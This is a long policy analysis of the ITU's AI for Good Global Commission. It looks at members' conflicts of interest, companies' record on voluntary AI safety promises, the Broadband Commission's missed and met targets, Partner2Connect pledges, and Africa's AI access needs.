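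His reluctance to take sides may suit a chairman who has to bring others together, which he is good at. At Salesforce's annual conference in September, he shared a stage with the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted companies to pace the development of AI, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought speed and safety could go together. Huang and a co-founder of Anthropic are both Commissioners, so the company members can't be expected to vote as a bloc on AI Trust.

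Benioff also owns the American news magazine TIME, as disclosed in his biography. TIME covers AI and the people who build it, so its readers should know about his role when it reports on the Commission.

### What safeguards are public?

The founders have published no rules on conflicts of interest, though they may have agreed on some in private. Neither the *Strategic Overview* nor the "About Us" page saved in August mentions declarations of interests, limits on funding from members' companies, or recusal from decisions in which a member has a stake. The ITU publishes a yearly list of its cash sponsors, but that covers money paid to the agency, not what the Commissioners own.

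Some interests, such as Huang's chip business, are too well known to need disclosure, but investments are harder to see. Two Commissioners run investment firms, and an investor may own part of a little-known start-up. If a call to action recommended that start-up's software to schools, a head teacher would want to know which Commissioners stood to profit.

International bodies that give scientific advice already have ways to deal with this, as Tucker and colleagues explain:

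- The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The IPCC's member states meet as a plenary to decide its procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Commission has no equivalent meeting, though ITU member states could ask Bogdan-Martin to propose a conflict-of-interest policy.

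Requiring members to disclose their interests may not be enough. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has such a rule, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in its preliminary report or the documents about its organisation. They say this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They want it to publish full declarations, and also to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal, because disclosing an interest doesn't limit its effect.

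The Commission couldn't simply copy those rules, because scientific panels assess evidence and the Commission wants promises of action, often from companies that have an interest. If Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had to leave whenever members discussed computing power, the discussion would lose the people best able to supply it. A better arrangement would let these companies give evidence and make offers, while members with no stake in the sale wrote the recommendation. Each call to action could name its drafters and list the companies likely to profit from it. This would cost little, and the secretariat could do it before the 2027 meeting.

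### What became of earlier promises

Several companies on the Commission have made voluntary promises about AI before. The closest precedent is the set of safety commitments from the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments held in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models.

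The companies promised to assess their most advanced models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would decide in advance how much risk was too much, and explain what they would do if a model reached that point. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. They also promised to publish these plans, usually called safety frameworks, before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

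Many missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the pledge, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The ITU mentioned the deadline and a civil society tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), well before it launched the Commission.

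By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, as listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six hadn't, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Six companies represented on the Commission had signed in Seoul, and all six had published frameworks, a better record than that of the signatories as a whole. The table also includes the scores that Wang and colleagues gave for the promises to the White House.

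| Company | White House promises: score | Seoul: safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published |
| Google | 77% | Published |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published |
| Amazon | 67% | Published |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published |
| Salesforce | 50% | Not a signatory |
| Cohere | 43% | Published |

These seven companies averaged 63% on the White House promises, compared with 53% for all 16 that Wang and colleagues studied. Qualcomm and Sakana AI, the other two AI builders on the Commission, signed neither set of promises.

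The researchers split eight broad promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the company may have kept some work secret, and some promises suited certain companies poorly. Salesforce, Nvidia and Cohere all scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but this matters less for a company that mainly uses other companies' models.

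No company earned the point for helping citizens understand what AI can and can't do, which is worrying for a Commission that wants to build public trust. The companies did much better on marking AI-generated images and audio. The eight that made systems to generate them averaged 84%, and most had helped run an industry group that sets a shared labelling standard. A specific promise with an agreed technical method was apparently easier to keep, or at least to check.

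A published framework can also be far from good. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the 12 Seoul frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

This was a hard test, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and the companies never promised to match them. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything.

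The frameworks' wording was a particular problem. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Nobody outside the company can tell when it has broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, and that plans for preventing loss of control were badly underdeveloped.

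Some of these weaknesses remained in 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI, which had signed in Seoul, with strong external testing. It also urged the company to make its risk thresholds measurable, stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and bring its positions on public policy into line with its safety promises. The Commission should watch for a similar mismatch between policy positions and promises among its own members, because a company could sign a call for responsible AI in Geneva while its lobbyists oppose a law with the same aim at home.

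Voluntary promises can still lead to law. California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states had passed modest AI laws that resembled what companies already did, while stricter bills had failed. Companies that write voluntary promises may therefore be shaping future laws, so it matters who else takes part in the discussions.

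### Public legitimacy without public duties

Presidents and ministers answer to courts, auditors and parliaments, though how well this works varies by country. Company heads answer mainly to their boards and shareholders. On the Commission, both hold the same title, which carries no published duties. A company can mention the title in a sales pitch to a health ministry, but the ministry gets no new right to inspect the product.

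Campaigners made this objection to the ITU's work before the Commission existed. In *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, written before an earlier AI for Good summit, scholars and human rights advocates asked the UN to end its role in "legitimising" the AI industry. They were concerned about companies' alleged part in violations of international law. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *AI for social good*, the speaker also wanted the UN to end partnerships with "problematic companies".

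Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the 2026 summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means", as Stokel-Walker reported. Sonia Livingstone, who signed the July letter to the ITU, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups working on the ground are the quickest to hear from people AI has harmed. If she is right, a Commission without these groups may hear about problems late, even if its company members behave well.

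The presence of so many executives could also reduce public support for the Commission, which would be awkward because it wants the public to trust AI. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, expected "skepticism or even backlash", and pointed to polls in which people had little confidence in large technology companies and worried about the companies' closeness to politicians.

Supporters can reply that excluding companies would make them less accountable. Nvidia and Google would still build AI, and their executives would still meet presidents, but in private and one at a time. On the Commission, Togo's minister can question Huang in front of 42 other members, and Huang will have to face them again the next year.

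This is a good argument for inviting companies, but it doesn't show that they need equal membership. Companies sat with all 193 UN member states at the Global Dialogue in July, according to Brookings, and could speak there without deciding the result. The Commission's founders could reasonably answer that executives are more willing to carry out a plan they helped write, and that few chief executives would come every year just to be questioned.

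The reply also depends on Commissioners using the meetings to hold one another to account. The founders haven't asked them to, and outsiders don't know whether anyone asked a difficult question on 8 July. The White House promises suggest that general pledges alone don't hold companies to account. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues found only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, that shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed separate agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

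Seats on the Commission would be easier to defend if members had to report on their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly, six months after making a promise, on what they have done about each part of it. The Commission could make this a condition of membership for both companies and governments. Benioff could go first by publishing what Salesforce has done about the promises it made to the White House in 2023.

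## What did the Broadband Commission, its model, achieve?

The Broadband Commission spent 15 years urging governments and companies to bring more people online. It published a long series of reports and helped start a project that connects schools. It also set seven targets for 2025. The world met one and missed four, and nobody can properly measure the other two. Internet use grew enormously over those years, but there is little evidence of how much the Broadband Commission contributed.

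### A president, a telecoms billionaire and two UN agencies

The ITU and UNESCO set up the Broadband Commission in 2010, after the 2007–08 financial crisis. Many governments had included broadband in their stimulus plans, expecting it to help their economies recover. Kagame co-chaired the commission until it ended in 2025, alongside Carlos Slim, the Mexican businessman whose family controls the phone company América Móvil. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO were vice-chairs, and "hundreds" of other people served as members, according to the Broadband Commission's *Commissioners* page.

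The founders of the AI for Good Commission kept most of this arrangement. Kagame is co-chair again, with a different businessman as the other co-chair, and the ITU's chief is vice-chair. UNESCO is no longer part of the leadership, though its head is a member. Four more people have served on both bodies: Christel Heydemann of Orange, Sunil Bharti Mittal of Bharti, Ralph Mupita of MTN and Xu Ziyang of ZTE.

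The Broadband Commission had a different mix of members, however. The final report on the targets, ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband* (2025), lists 47 people, including the four leaders. About 17 of them, a little over a third, came from companies, compared with 61% on the new Commission. Eleven came from the UN system, among them the heads of the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the UN refugee agency. Two were university professors. Beeban Kidron represented the 5Rights Foundation, which later signed the July 2026 letter asking the ITU for civil society participation.

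The Broadband Commission's main product was *The State of Broadband*, a yearly report on who had internet access, what it cost and how people used it. The series web page (Broadband Commission, *The State of Broadband*, 2025) presents it as the joint work of more than 40 Commissioners, but staff probably did most of the writing. The 2025 report on the targets lists one writer, Phillippa Biggs, and says that ITU and UNESCO staff directed and reviewed the work and Commissioners contributed to it.

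Working groups studied narrower problems. The GSMA and the International Trade Centre, a UN-backed agency that helps small firms export, co-chaired one on small businesses. That group published a report on what keeps such firms offline.

Munga, the Carnegie fellow, counts 15 *State of Broadband* reports and more than 70 policy recommendations from the Broadband Commission. She also credits it with helping to start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. Giga is probably the most useful precedent for the AI for Good Commission, because outsiders can check whether a school has a working connection. But UNICEF and the ITU run Giga, so the Broadband Commission deserves credit only for the idea and early support.

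Companies with seats could also use the reports to promote themselves. The 2025 report includes glowing accounts of services and training schemes at Vodacom and Korea Telecom, and cites the companies as the source. Erik Ekudden of Ericsson, which makes network equipment, used his contribution to argue that "a broad approach to regulating AI technology should be avoided". A case study on mobile prices discusses Telcel, Mexico's dominant operator, without mentioning that it belongs to América Móvil, which the co-chair's family controls.

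The report labels these contributions, and companies often know the most about their own projects. But a minister reading a UN report on broadband may mistake a company's description of its work for an independent finding. The AI for Good Commission would have the same problem with any reports it publishes, and a larger share of its members come from companies than on the Broadband Commission.

### The seven targets for 2025

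The Broadband Commission called its goals "advocacy targets". It would campaign for them but didn't control the money or laws needed to reach them. The table compares each target with the result for 2025 or the nearest available year. The figures come from the final report, the ITU (2025) on prices, and the ITU's yearly collection of statistics, *Measuring digital development* (2025).

| Target for 2025 | Latest result | Verdict |
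|---|---|---|
| 1. Every country has a funded broadband plan, or counts broadband as part of universal service | 167 countries had a plan or similar strategy in 2024, down from 170 in 2022 | Missed |
| 2. Basic broadband in developing countries costs less than 2% of average monthly income | In 2025, about four in ten low- and middle-income economies met this for fixed or mobile broadband | Missed |
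| 3a. 75% of the world's people are online | 74% in 2025 | Missed by one point |
| 3b. 65% are online in low- and middle-income countries | Roughly 70% in 2025 (calculated below) | Probably met |
| 3c. 35% are online in the least developed countries | 34% in 2025 | Missed by one point |
| 4. 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Only 22 to 39 countries have data, depending on the skill | Not measurable |
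| 5. 40% of the world's people use digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received a digital payment in 2021 | Met |
| 6. The share of small businesses without a connection halves between 2018 and 2025 | No global figures | Not measurable |
| 7. Women and men are equal on all the other targets | Women's rate of internet use was 92% of men's in 2025, the same as in 2019 | Missed |

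Target 5, on digital finance, was met in 2021, so the ITU and UNESCO were slightly too harsh when they concluded in June 2025 that the targets "have not yet been achieved". Even assuming that no children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population, used digital payments, about 48% of all people did.

They also seem to have overlooked a success in target 3. Their report puts internet use in low- and middle-income countries at 54% in 2024, well below the target of 65%. But it also gives 68% for the world and 93% for high-income countries, which have about a sixth of the world's population. Those figures imply about 63% for the rest of the world. The 54% probably refers to lower-middle-income countries alone, a smaller group that often has the same abbreviation. The same calculation with the ITU's 2025 figures, 74% for the world and 94% for high-income countries, gives about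 70%, which is above the target.

The two near misses in target 3 don't mean much, because the ITU's estimates can change by more than the one point between a hit and a miss. It first estimated that 68% of the world was online in 2024 and later raised this to 71%. The ITU (2026) puts internet use at 76% this year, which is above the 75% target, but the target was titled "Get everyone online" and 2 billion people are still offline.

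Revisions also changed the result for women. In June 2025 the ITU and UNESCO reported that the gap was closing, with women's rate of use rising from 90% of men's in 2019 to 94% in 2024. Later that year, with newer data, the ITU found no progress since 2019. Its latest figure, for 2026, is again 94%. The ITU counts anything between 98% and 102% as parity, so every version of the figures falls short of the target.

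The price target was the most precise, but a country could meet it while many of its people still couldn't afford a device to use the cheap data. The target requires the cheapest broadband plan to cost less than 2% of average monthly income. In the least developed countries, the typical price of mobile broadband is still 6.1% of income, three times the limit. Devices can cost far more. In a 2020 survey that the final report cites, the cheapest smartphone from Jio, a leading Indian operator, cost about twice the average monthly income, although mobile data in India was among the cheapest in the world. In Sierra Leone, the average person would have had to save six months' salary for a phone.

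Targets 4 and 6 had a more basic fault, because few governments collect the data needed to measure them. Measuring digital skills takes detailed, expensive surveys, which mostly rich countries carry out. Online surveys also miss the people with the fewest skills. For small businesses, the final report has good figures for the European Union but very little data for elsewhere. One survey of 3,325 very small African firms found that about 7% used the internet for business, ranging from 1% in Rwanda, the co-chair's country, to 24% in South Africa.

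### Did it "deliver results"?

According to allAfrica, Kagame said at the AI for Good Commission's launch in July 2026 that the Broadband Commission had "delivered results", since every continent had become better connected. Munga thinks the body is both a template and a warning for its successor, because "elevating an issue is not the same as closing a gap". They disagree partly because Kagame compares the world in 2025 with the world in 2010, while Munga compares it with what the Broadband Commission had said it should achieve.

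Kagame is right that connectivity rose. In 2010, about a fifth of people in developing countries were online, compared with almost three-quarters in richer ones (ITU, 2011). Every region has made progress since, including Africa, where the figure is still only 36%. But he also implies that the Broadband Commission caused the rise. A simple check is whether internet use grew faster after 2010 than before. The table uses yearly data from *Internet users for the World*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

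| Period | Share of the world online | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 6.7% to 15.6% | 1.8 points |
| 2005 to 2010 | 15.6% to 28.5% | 2.6 points |
| 2010 to 2015 | 28.5% to 39.9% | 2.3 points |
| 2015 to 2020 | 39.9% to 59.3% | 3.9 points |

Growth was slightly slower in the Broadband Commission's first five years than in the previous five. It then sped up, mostly in 2019 and 2020. From 2010 to 2018, growth averaged 2.5 points a year, almost exactly the rate before 2010.

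The late acceleration has other likely causes. The share of the world online rose by about six points in 2020, when the pandemic pushed work, school and shopping onto the internet. This was the largest jump on record, according to World Bank data in Voronoi's *Internet Usage is Still Very Low in Parts of Asia & Africa* (2024). Growth in India also contributed, as the share of Indians using the internet rose from about 20% in 2018 to more than half by 2022. This added over 400 million people, more than a quarter of the world's new users in those years. Bharti, one of India's largest operators, had a seat on the Broadband Commission through Mittal, but it had commercial reasons to sign up customers regardless of the Commission.

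These figures don't prove that the Broadband Commission had no effect. A broadband plan that a government adopted in 2012 might not have led to working cables until 2017. Connecting people also gets harder as those left are poorer and live further from cities, so growth might have slowed more without the campaign. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Commission. A rise on every continent is consistent with its advice having worked, but also with phone companies simply continuing to sell phones.

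Individual policies would provide better evidence. For example, the 2025 report repeats a campaign group's advice to cut taxes on cheap phones. An evaluator could find out which governments had done this, ask officials where they got the idea, and compare internet use in their countries with use in similar countries that had not cut the taxes. If the officials named the Broadband Commission and internet use had risen more in their countries, Kagame would have a strong case.

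Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of this kind. In the final report, the ITU and UNESCO describe several national programmes, such as Uganda's digital strategy of August 2024 and a digital readiness survey in Guyana, but they don't credit the Broadband Commission's advice for any of them. Their claim for the Broadband Commission is much smaller than Kagame's and easier to believe. They write that operators and other infrastructure providers helped to deliver economic growth, and hope that the Broadband Commission's own work "continues to raise awareness".

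The 2% price target is the clearest sign of the Broadband Commission's influence. A year after the Commission closed, the ITU still measures countries against the target and calls it "widely recognized". In 2026 the ITU reported that landlocked developing countries and small island states had, as groups, met it for mobile broadband for the first time. A regulator in a country with expensive data can point to the target as an accepted international limit when arguing with operators. The Commission's records also don't show whether any regulator has lowered a price this way.

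### Partner2Connect and its $100 billion

On 8 July 2026, the day the AI for Good Commission first met, Partner2Connect, the ITU's separate pledge drive for connectivity, announced that its pledges had passed $100 billion. The Star's *UN says pledges for global connectivity project pass US$100bil* (2026) describes the drive's purpose as expanding digital access in the hardest places to connect.

The Star reports that the ITU set the $100 billion target when it launched the programme in 2021. An ITU list of press releases suggests that the target came later, in May 2023, after pledges had reached almost $30 billion. Pledges stood at $73 billion in March 2025 and $82 billion a year later. The last $18 billion was pledged in about four months, twice as much as in the previous year. The ITU reached the target almost half a year before its deadline at the end of 2026.

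The total counts promises rather than spending, though. The ITU's announcement of the milestone (2026) refers to "commitments". *Africa benefits from connectivity milestone* (ITWeb Africa, 2026) reports that, according to the ITU, projects are under way in more than 190 countries, so some of the money is being used. But this doesn't show how much, because a project can be under way whether a company has spent 5% or 95% of its budget.

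It also matters whether the money is new. The March 2026 pledges include $1.7 billion from the Saudi operator Mobily for data centres, undersea cables and 5G networks, and $500 million from the Qatari group Ooredoo for optical fibre in the Middle East and North Africa, according to ICT Business' *Over $82 Billion Pledged to ITU's Partner2Connect Coalition* (2026). Phone companies routinely make investments like these. If Mobily had already planned the spending, its pledge raised the ITU's total without adding anything to the world's networks.

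The sum also doesn't show who benefits. Nearly everyone in Saudi Arabia is already online, so a data centre there would do less for the world's 2 billion unconnected people than a much cheaper phone mast in rural Chad. An undersea cable might help several poorer countries along its route, or mainly give existing customers faster video. To judge the programme, outsiders would also need to know how much partners have spent, how much of that they spent because of the programme, and how many people came online as a result.

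The AI for Good Commission is likely to collect similar promises, since its founders want to secure commitments between governments and companies. A cloud company, for instance, could value donated computing time at full list price even if the machines would otherwise have been idle. The secretariat could avoid inflated totals by publishing what each member promised, what it had delivered a year later, and how many people had used it.

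### What carries over to AI

Some of the Broadband Commission's methods should work again. A president can still get chief executives to attend a meeting, and an annual report can still give campaigners and officials numbers to cite. Kagame's 15 years as co-chair should also help, especially if he steers the new commission away from the kinds of targets that turned out to be impossible to measure.

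The gap between coverage and use is a further lesson for AI Access. According to the final report, only about 5% of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage in 2022, while 38% lived within it and didn't use it. Price, lack of skills and lack of interest kept many more people offline than lack of coverage did. If the AI for Good Commission concentrates on data centres, a country could likewise end up with plenty of computing power but clinics that have no software in the local language and no staff trained to use it.

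The Broadband Commission also had an easier subject. Almost everyone agreed that more people should have internet access, and each new user was a potential customer for Orange or MTN. AI Access and AI Impact are similar, since they mostly involve companies supplying more of what they sell. But AI Trust may require a company to delay a product, pay for outside testing or admit that something went wrong, and the Broadband Commission's history shows little about how to persuade members to do that.

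Progress will also be harder to measure. A national survey in any country can ask "Did you use the internet in the last three months?", and the ITU has collected the answers for decades. No question about AI trust is equally simple. Surveys can ask whether people trust AI, but in a country with unreliable products, a high score would mean that people trust products they shouldn't. Even a count of AI users would treat a student who asks a chatbot for jokes the same as a nurse who relies on one to choose a dose.

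AI also changes faster than broadband. The Broadband Commission could set a target years in advance, for 2025, because an internet connection would still be useful by then. A goal for AI set in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028, for example if it specified a model or a type of chip. Targets based on what people can do with AI would last longer than targets based on equipment.

Numerical targets are the most important feature of the Broadband Commission that the AI for Good Commission has not copied. It had published none by early December 2026. The Broadband Commission missed most of its targets, but because they were public, Munga could point to the failures and the ITU could report which countries were falling behind.

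The founders still have time to add targets. The Broadband Commission evidently kept adjusting its own, since its target for small businesses counts from 2018, eight years after it began. Its 2% price limit would be a good starting point for AI Access. The AI for Good Commission could ask that, by 2030, a basic AI service in the main local language cost no more than a set percentage of average income in every developing country. That cost would include the data to run the service and a share of the price of the phone. The ITU already collects data prices, so it would only need to add the prices of the service and the phone, and check that the service is available in the main local language.

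## What does the Commission offer Africa and the rest of the Global South?

The Commission gives Africa eight of its 44 founding seats, one of the two co-chairs and regular contact with companies that own AI models, chips and phone networks. No government from Latin America or the Pacific is a member. The Commission has no money to distribute, and people who aren't members make many of the decisions that keep AI out of reach in poorer countries, such as where to build power lines and how heavily to tax phones.

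### Eight African seats

*Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) reported Africa's eight seats three days after the first meeting. The list of founding members in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* gives the same total if the count includes Africans who run international organisations.

| Member | Post | Answers to |
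|---|---|---|
| Paul Kagame | President, co-chair of the Commission | Rwanda |
| Emma Theofelus | Minister | Namibia |
| Bosun Tijani | Minister | Nigeria |
| Cina Lawson | Minister | Togo |
| Lerato Dorothy Mataboge | Commissioner for infrastructure and energy | The African Union |
| Ralph Mupita | Chief executive of MTN | MTN's board and shareholders |
| Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (Nigerian) | Head of the World Trade Organization | Its members worldwide |
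| Khaled El-Enany (Egyptian) | Head of UNESCO | Its members worldwide |

Only the first five can speak for African governments. Okonjo-Iweala and El-Enany are former ministers in Nigeria and Egypt, so they know first-hand what a poorer country's government can and can't do. But their organisations also serve Brazil, Japan and France, which would object if they favoured one continent. Mupita speaks for a South African phone company that earns its money in African markets.

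As Munga writes, Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the Commission, with four of the eight national governments. Its 18% of the seats is close to its share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth. She adds that Vodafone and Orange have large African businesses. Their executives know those markets well, but mainly from selling there.

### Regions with little or no voice

The other four governments are those of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore. No government from Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific, South Asia or the Arab world is represented.

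Five or six of the eight governments come from the Global South, depending on the definition. The count of six is based on a list of countries on the AI for Good Global Commission's home page, which the ITU used for ticketing at its 2024 summit. The list puts both Kazakhstan and Singapore in developing regions. Five is a fairer count because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world.

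Governments not represented on the Commission have problems that the present members may not think of. In 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable, and repairs took about five weeks. A minister from Tonga would probably ask whether a hospital's AI system still works when the cable is cut. A minister from Peru might ask who is collecting medical texts in Quechua. The promised new Commissioners could include such ministers, and two or three would make a noticeable difference.

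### Where the figures on the gap come from

The founders' figure of 2.2 billion people offline was the ITU's estimate for 2025. In November 2026 the ITU lowered that estimate to 2.1 billion and put the number for 2026 at 2 billion.

Munga's figure for internet use in Africa, 36%, also comes from the ITU. The ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives 70% for the Arab states, 77% for Asia-Pacific, and between 88% and 93% for Europe, the Americas and a group of former Soviet countries. The ITU counts Egypt, Morocco and most of their neighbours as Arab states, so its figure for Africa mostly describes the countries south of the Sahara. A figure for the whole continent would be somewhat higher.

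Africa has the largest share of people offline, but Asia-Pacific probably has the largest number. About 4.5 billion people live in that region, and if 23% of them are offline, that is roughly a billion people. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Indonesia have no minister on the Commission.

Most Africans who are offline live within reach of a signal. In November 2026 the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's people but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device (allAfrica, *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers*, 2026). Another 64% have coverage but don't use it, and the remaining 8% have no coverage. The GSMA blames the cost of devices, a lack of digital skills, and a shortage of local content and services. Its figure for use is lower than the ITU's partly because the ITU also counts people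 who borrow a phone or share a computer.

Getting online doesn't guarantee a connection good enough for AI. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and 5G reaches 4% of the population, according to the ITU. Mobile broadband traffic there averages 3.4 gigabytes per subscription a month, about a sixth of the amount in rich countries. That is plenty for typing questions to a chatbot, but a nurse who sends video of patients to a diagnostic service could use that much in days.

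Electricity is scarcer still in many places. Munga cites a World Bank estimate that 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have access to it. *Access to Electricity*, a newer source from the Bank's energy programme, ESMAP, reports that 563 million people in the region lack power, out of 655 million worldwide. In a population of about 1.3 billion, that suggests access has risen slightly, to a little over 55%.

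The figure for data centres is the least certain of the four. Munga writes that Africa has under 1% of the world's capacity, but she doesn't say who measured it, or whether "capacity" means floor space, electrical power or computing chips. The definition may not matter much, because even a full 1% would be only about a twentieth of Africa's share if capacity were spread evenly by population.

### What African governments had already asked for

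African governments set out what they want from AI before the Commission existed. The African Union's 2024 Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy aims to build skills and infrastructure, govern AI, attract investment and encourage cooperation. It gives priority to agriculture, health, education and climate change, which are close to the fields Benioff named before the first meeting.

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence followed in April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. It had 54 signatories, including the African Union, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation*. By Munga's summary, it sets seven priorities: talent, data, computing and digital infrastructure, innovation and markets, investment, governance, and coordination between institutions.

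Leaders at the same summit also agreed in principle to create an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, set it up that November. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists the Council's 15 members. Kagame chairs Smart Africa's board but isn't one of them. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (March 2026) reports that the Council first met in person early that year.

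Like the Commission, the Council is meant to make practical recommendations on AI, but its membership is quite different. Seven of its 15 members are ministers. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange, as well as Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, and Chenai Chair, who runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Companies hold about a third of the seats.

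The ITU helped choose the Council's members through an open call, which it ran with Smart Africa and the African Union's executive. The call drew more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities in government, business, universities and civil society. So the ITU had recent experience of open selection when it launched the Commission, but it has published no selection process for the Commission.

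Tijani and Lawson sit on both the Commission and the Council. Kagame, Bogdan-Martin and the holder of Mataboge's post also have seats on Smart Africa's board. The Council could therefore easily draft a proposal for these people to bring to Geneva, but the Commission's founders haven't announced any such arrangement.

### The AI divide

Munga lists five issues the Commission would have to address to be useful to Africa. The first is the shortage of what countries need to build and run AI, including data centres, good data, training and research. She writes that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists can get the computing power they need.

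Commissioners could improve that number within months if Amazon, Google and Microsoft reserved computing time for African universities. Researchers would need lasting access, because a team that loses it halfway through training a model may have to start again.

Providing phones would take longer. Qualcomm makes chips for them, and MTN, Orange and Vodafone could let customers pay for a handset in small instalments. The four African governments on the Commission could also cut taxes on cheap phones, if their finance ministries agreed to lose the revenue.

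Electricity supply is mostly outside the members' control. None of them runs a national grid or a development bank, and although Mataboge is responsible for energy policy at the African Union, the Union doesn't build power stations. The World Bank and the African Development Bank lead the main effort, Mission 300, which aims to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. It had reached 50 million by June 2026, according to SEforALL's *Universal Energy Access*. SEforALL, which supports the project, points out that the pace has nearly doubled since the start, but to meet its target Mission 300 now has to connect about 55 million people a year, more than it had connected in total by June.

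A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, and its owner can usually pay more for it than villagers can. If a government connects the data centre first, AI Access could delay electricity for people who have none. The owner could instead pay for a new solar plant large enough to supply people nearby as well, and Amazon or Microsoft could promise to build data centres only on those terms.

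### The $60 billion fund

Munga's second issue is money. In April 2025, the Africa Declaration announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to pay for AI infrastructure. Almost 16 months later, Munga wrote that the fund was "yet to take off". Four of the five African policymakers on the Commission (Kagame, Mataboge, Lawson and Tijani) attended the Declaration's launch, so they should know what has delayed the fund.

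The fund's size has been announced, but before it can finance anything it needs contributors, a legal home, managers and projects that can earn the money back. Earning it back can be hard. A data centre in Lagos would have to buy its chips in dollars, while most of its customers would pay in Nigerian naira. If the naira fell sharply, the owner could be unable to repay the loan even with the data centre full. Because of this risk, lenders either charge high interest or don't lend.

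Munga suggests "blended financing", in which governments, development banks or charities take on the riskiest part of an investment so that private investors will pay for the rest. For example, a development bank might agree to bear the first $20 million of any losses on a $100 million data centre. A pension fund that would not have financed the whole project might then lend the other $80 million.

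The Commission can't lend money or guarantee a loan, but its members could help bring in customers. MTN could sign a ten-year contract for part of the building. Tijani could ask Nigerian ministries to move their records there. Microsoft could rent space for its own cloud service instead of building a rival centre. The owner could then show these contracts to a bank as evidence of future income. Lu Zhang and Chamath Palihapitiya, who head the two investment firms on the Commission, could also explain what, if anything, would persuade them to invest in such a fund.

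The Commission has no control over public contributions, because finance ministers and parliaments decide them, and AI has to compete with roads and water for the money. The African Development Bank estimates Africa's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at $68 billion to $100 billion. Even if the AI fund reached its full size, it would be smaller than one year's shortfall.

Starting with a smaller fund might help. A $600 million fund that built one data centre and a few university computing labs would be more useful to African researchers than a $60 billion fund that exists only in a declaration. It would also give later investors a record to judge. The Commissioners could propose this in their first call to action and say which of them would be the first customers.

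### Rules, uses and harms

Munga's third issue is governance. She sees African countries starting to move from strategies to laws, with Nigeria among the first. She thinks the Commission could promote technical standards and work with the organisations that write them. Estonia and Singapore could also lend experienced officials to a country drafting its first AI law.

Advice can't make up for a small market. An AI company that disliked Togo's rules could stop serving its fewer than 10 million people, but it would be more reluctant to leave Nigeria, which has more than 200 million. Togo would be in a stronger position if the African Union's 55 members adopted similar rules. Mataboge could take that idea back to the Union, but each country's legislature would have to act on it, and the AI companies on the Commission may prefer to deal with small countries one at a time.

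The fourth issue is finding good uses for AI in the African Union's priority sectors, and Munga especially wants young Africans to develop them. She cites Ethiopia's 5 Million Coders Initiative, a training programme. She warns that African economies can't provide enough formal jobs for the talent they produce, and that unemployment has helped drive youth protests in many countries.

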